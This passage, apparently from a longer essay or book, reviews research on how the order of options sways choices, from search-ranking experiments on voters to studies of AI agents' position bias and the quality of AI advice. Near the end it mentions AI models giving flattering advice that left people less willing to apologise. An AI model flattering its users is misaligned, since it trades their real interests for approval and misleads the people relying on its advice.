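### Does the order of the options change the choice?

In the invented example of a menu for a million letter-writers, 70 per cent of people take the first option. The best-known experiments on whether order has an effect anywhere near that large used search results rather than AI advice.

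In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the American experiments, people used a mock search engine to research two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Everyone could read the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw the pages favouring the rival first. In the largest American experiment, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1 per cent, so a candidate with 100 supporters before the search would have about 137 after it.

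Many participants didn't notice the bias, and Epstein and Robertson could hide it better by moving one page that favoured the other candidate close to the top. Voters who missed the bias were influenced without knowing it, as Ford thought people could follow God's aim without knowing it.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, as part of a study of 3,600 people in 39 countries, and found almost the same shift, 39 per cent. This time they also tested warnings. A notice that the ranking was biased cut the shift to 22.1 per cent, and a more detailed one cut it to 13.8 per cent, but people who knew about the bias still shifted in its direction. Only alternating the results, so that neither candidate's pages dominated the top, removed the effect.

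These warnings worked better than the AI labels in the experiments on flattery, probably because they were more specific. Someone who reads "This ranking favours one candidate" knows what to correct for, which they wouldn't know from "an AI wrote this". All the participants in the UK trial were told to treat the advice with caution, and most still reported following it.

In a later experiment, Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results in more or less biased orders. They found no effect of order on how far opinions changed. Participants seemed to move towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read.

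The conflict may come from differences in how much people knew beforehand. Most Americans know very little about Australian politicians, so they had few opinions to weigh against the ranking. People who already lean one way on a familiar issue have more opinions to weigh. If so, the order of four replies to an old friend should matter little, because the user knows the friend. The order should matter more when a superintelligence ranks options that its user doesn't understand, such as medical treatments or investments.

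The length of the list probably matters too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares AI agents with the human participants in Music Lab, an earlier online experiment that let them choose songs from a list of 48. When the songs were in random order, position influenced people more than it influenced the AI agents, probably because few people bother to look through 48 titles. Position would probably influence people less in a list of four, which almost anyone can read in full.

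None of these experiments tested what happens when an adviser leaves out an option, as the invented menu left out mediation. In the search experiments, a suspicious user could still find every page by scrolling far enough.

### How well does AI choose?

Following advice without much checking would be less of a problem if the advice were reliably good. AI research provides the clearest test of how well AI chooses among options, because researchers can run the options and measure the results.

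*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set up something close to an advisory system. The model under test decided which experiments to run, described them in words and interpreted the results, but it couldn't write or run any code, so a separate AI agent did that. Unlike a person taking advice, this agent had no say in whether an experiment was worth running. There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task.

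The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above human level. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

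On every task, the model could see a score after each experiment and use it to plan the next. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested four tasks without the score, and the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had the score. Still, losing the score probably made some difference, and quarrels between friends have no such score.

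*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI models rank experiments before anyone runs them. Six models read recent research papers, proposed five small experiments for each paper, and ranked the five. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of the five 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well, and the models mostly ranked their ideas in the order they had thought of them.

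Kanke's judges were all AI models, and no humans did the same task, so the result doesn't show that people rank better. Together, the two studies suggest that AI is better at choosing when it can try something, see the result and choose again, but a person deciding how to answer a letter usually gets one try.

The order in which AI models receive options also affects what they choose. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose the first product it saw in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected of an agent unaffected by order. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports a smaller effect on average, with models recommending the fifth hotel on a list about 4 percentage points less often than the first. Position hardly affected most of the models, but for one older Google model the advantage of coming first was about 26 points.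 An adviser that takes its options from a shop or a search engine could therefore pass on some of that company's ordering as its own judgement.

The best available measure of personal advice is usually what experienced people think of it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. They asked people who give advice in their work, such as teachers and counsellors, to compare replies without knowing who had written them. The raters preferred replies from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 to the ones Reddit users had voted best, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on everything except flattery, so a model that does better on standard tests isn't always a better adviser.

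These raters judged how good the advice looked, and nobody in that study tried it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also thought highly of the flattering replies that made them less willing to apologise. In the UK trial, people did report acting on GPT-4o's advice, but a few weeks later they were no better off than people who had talked about their hobbies.
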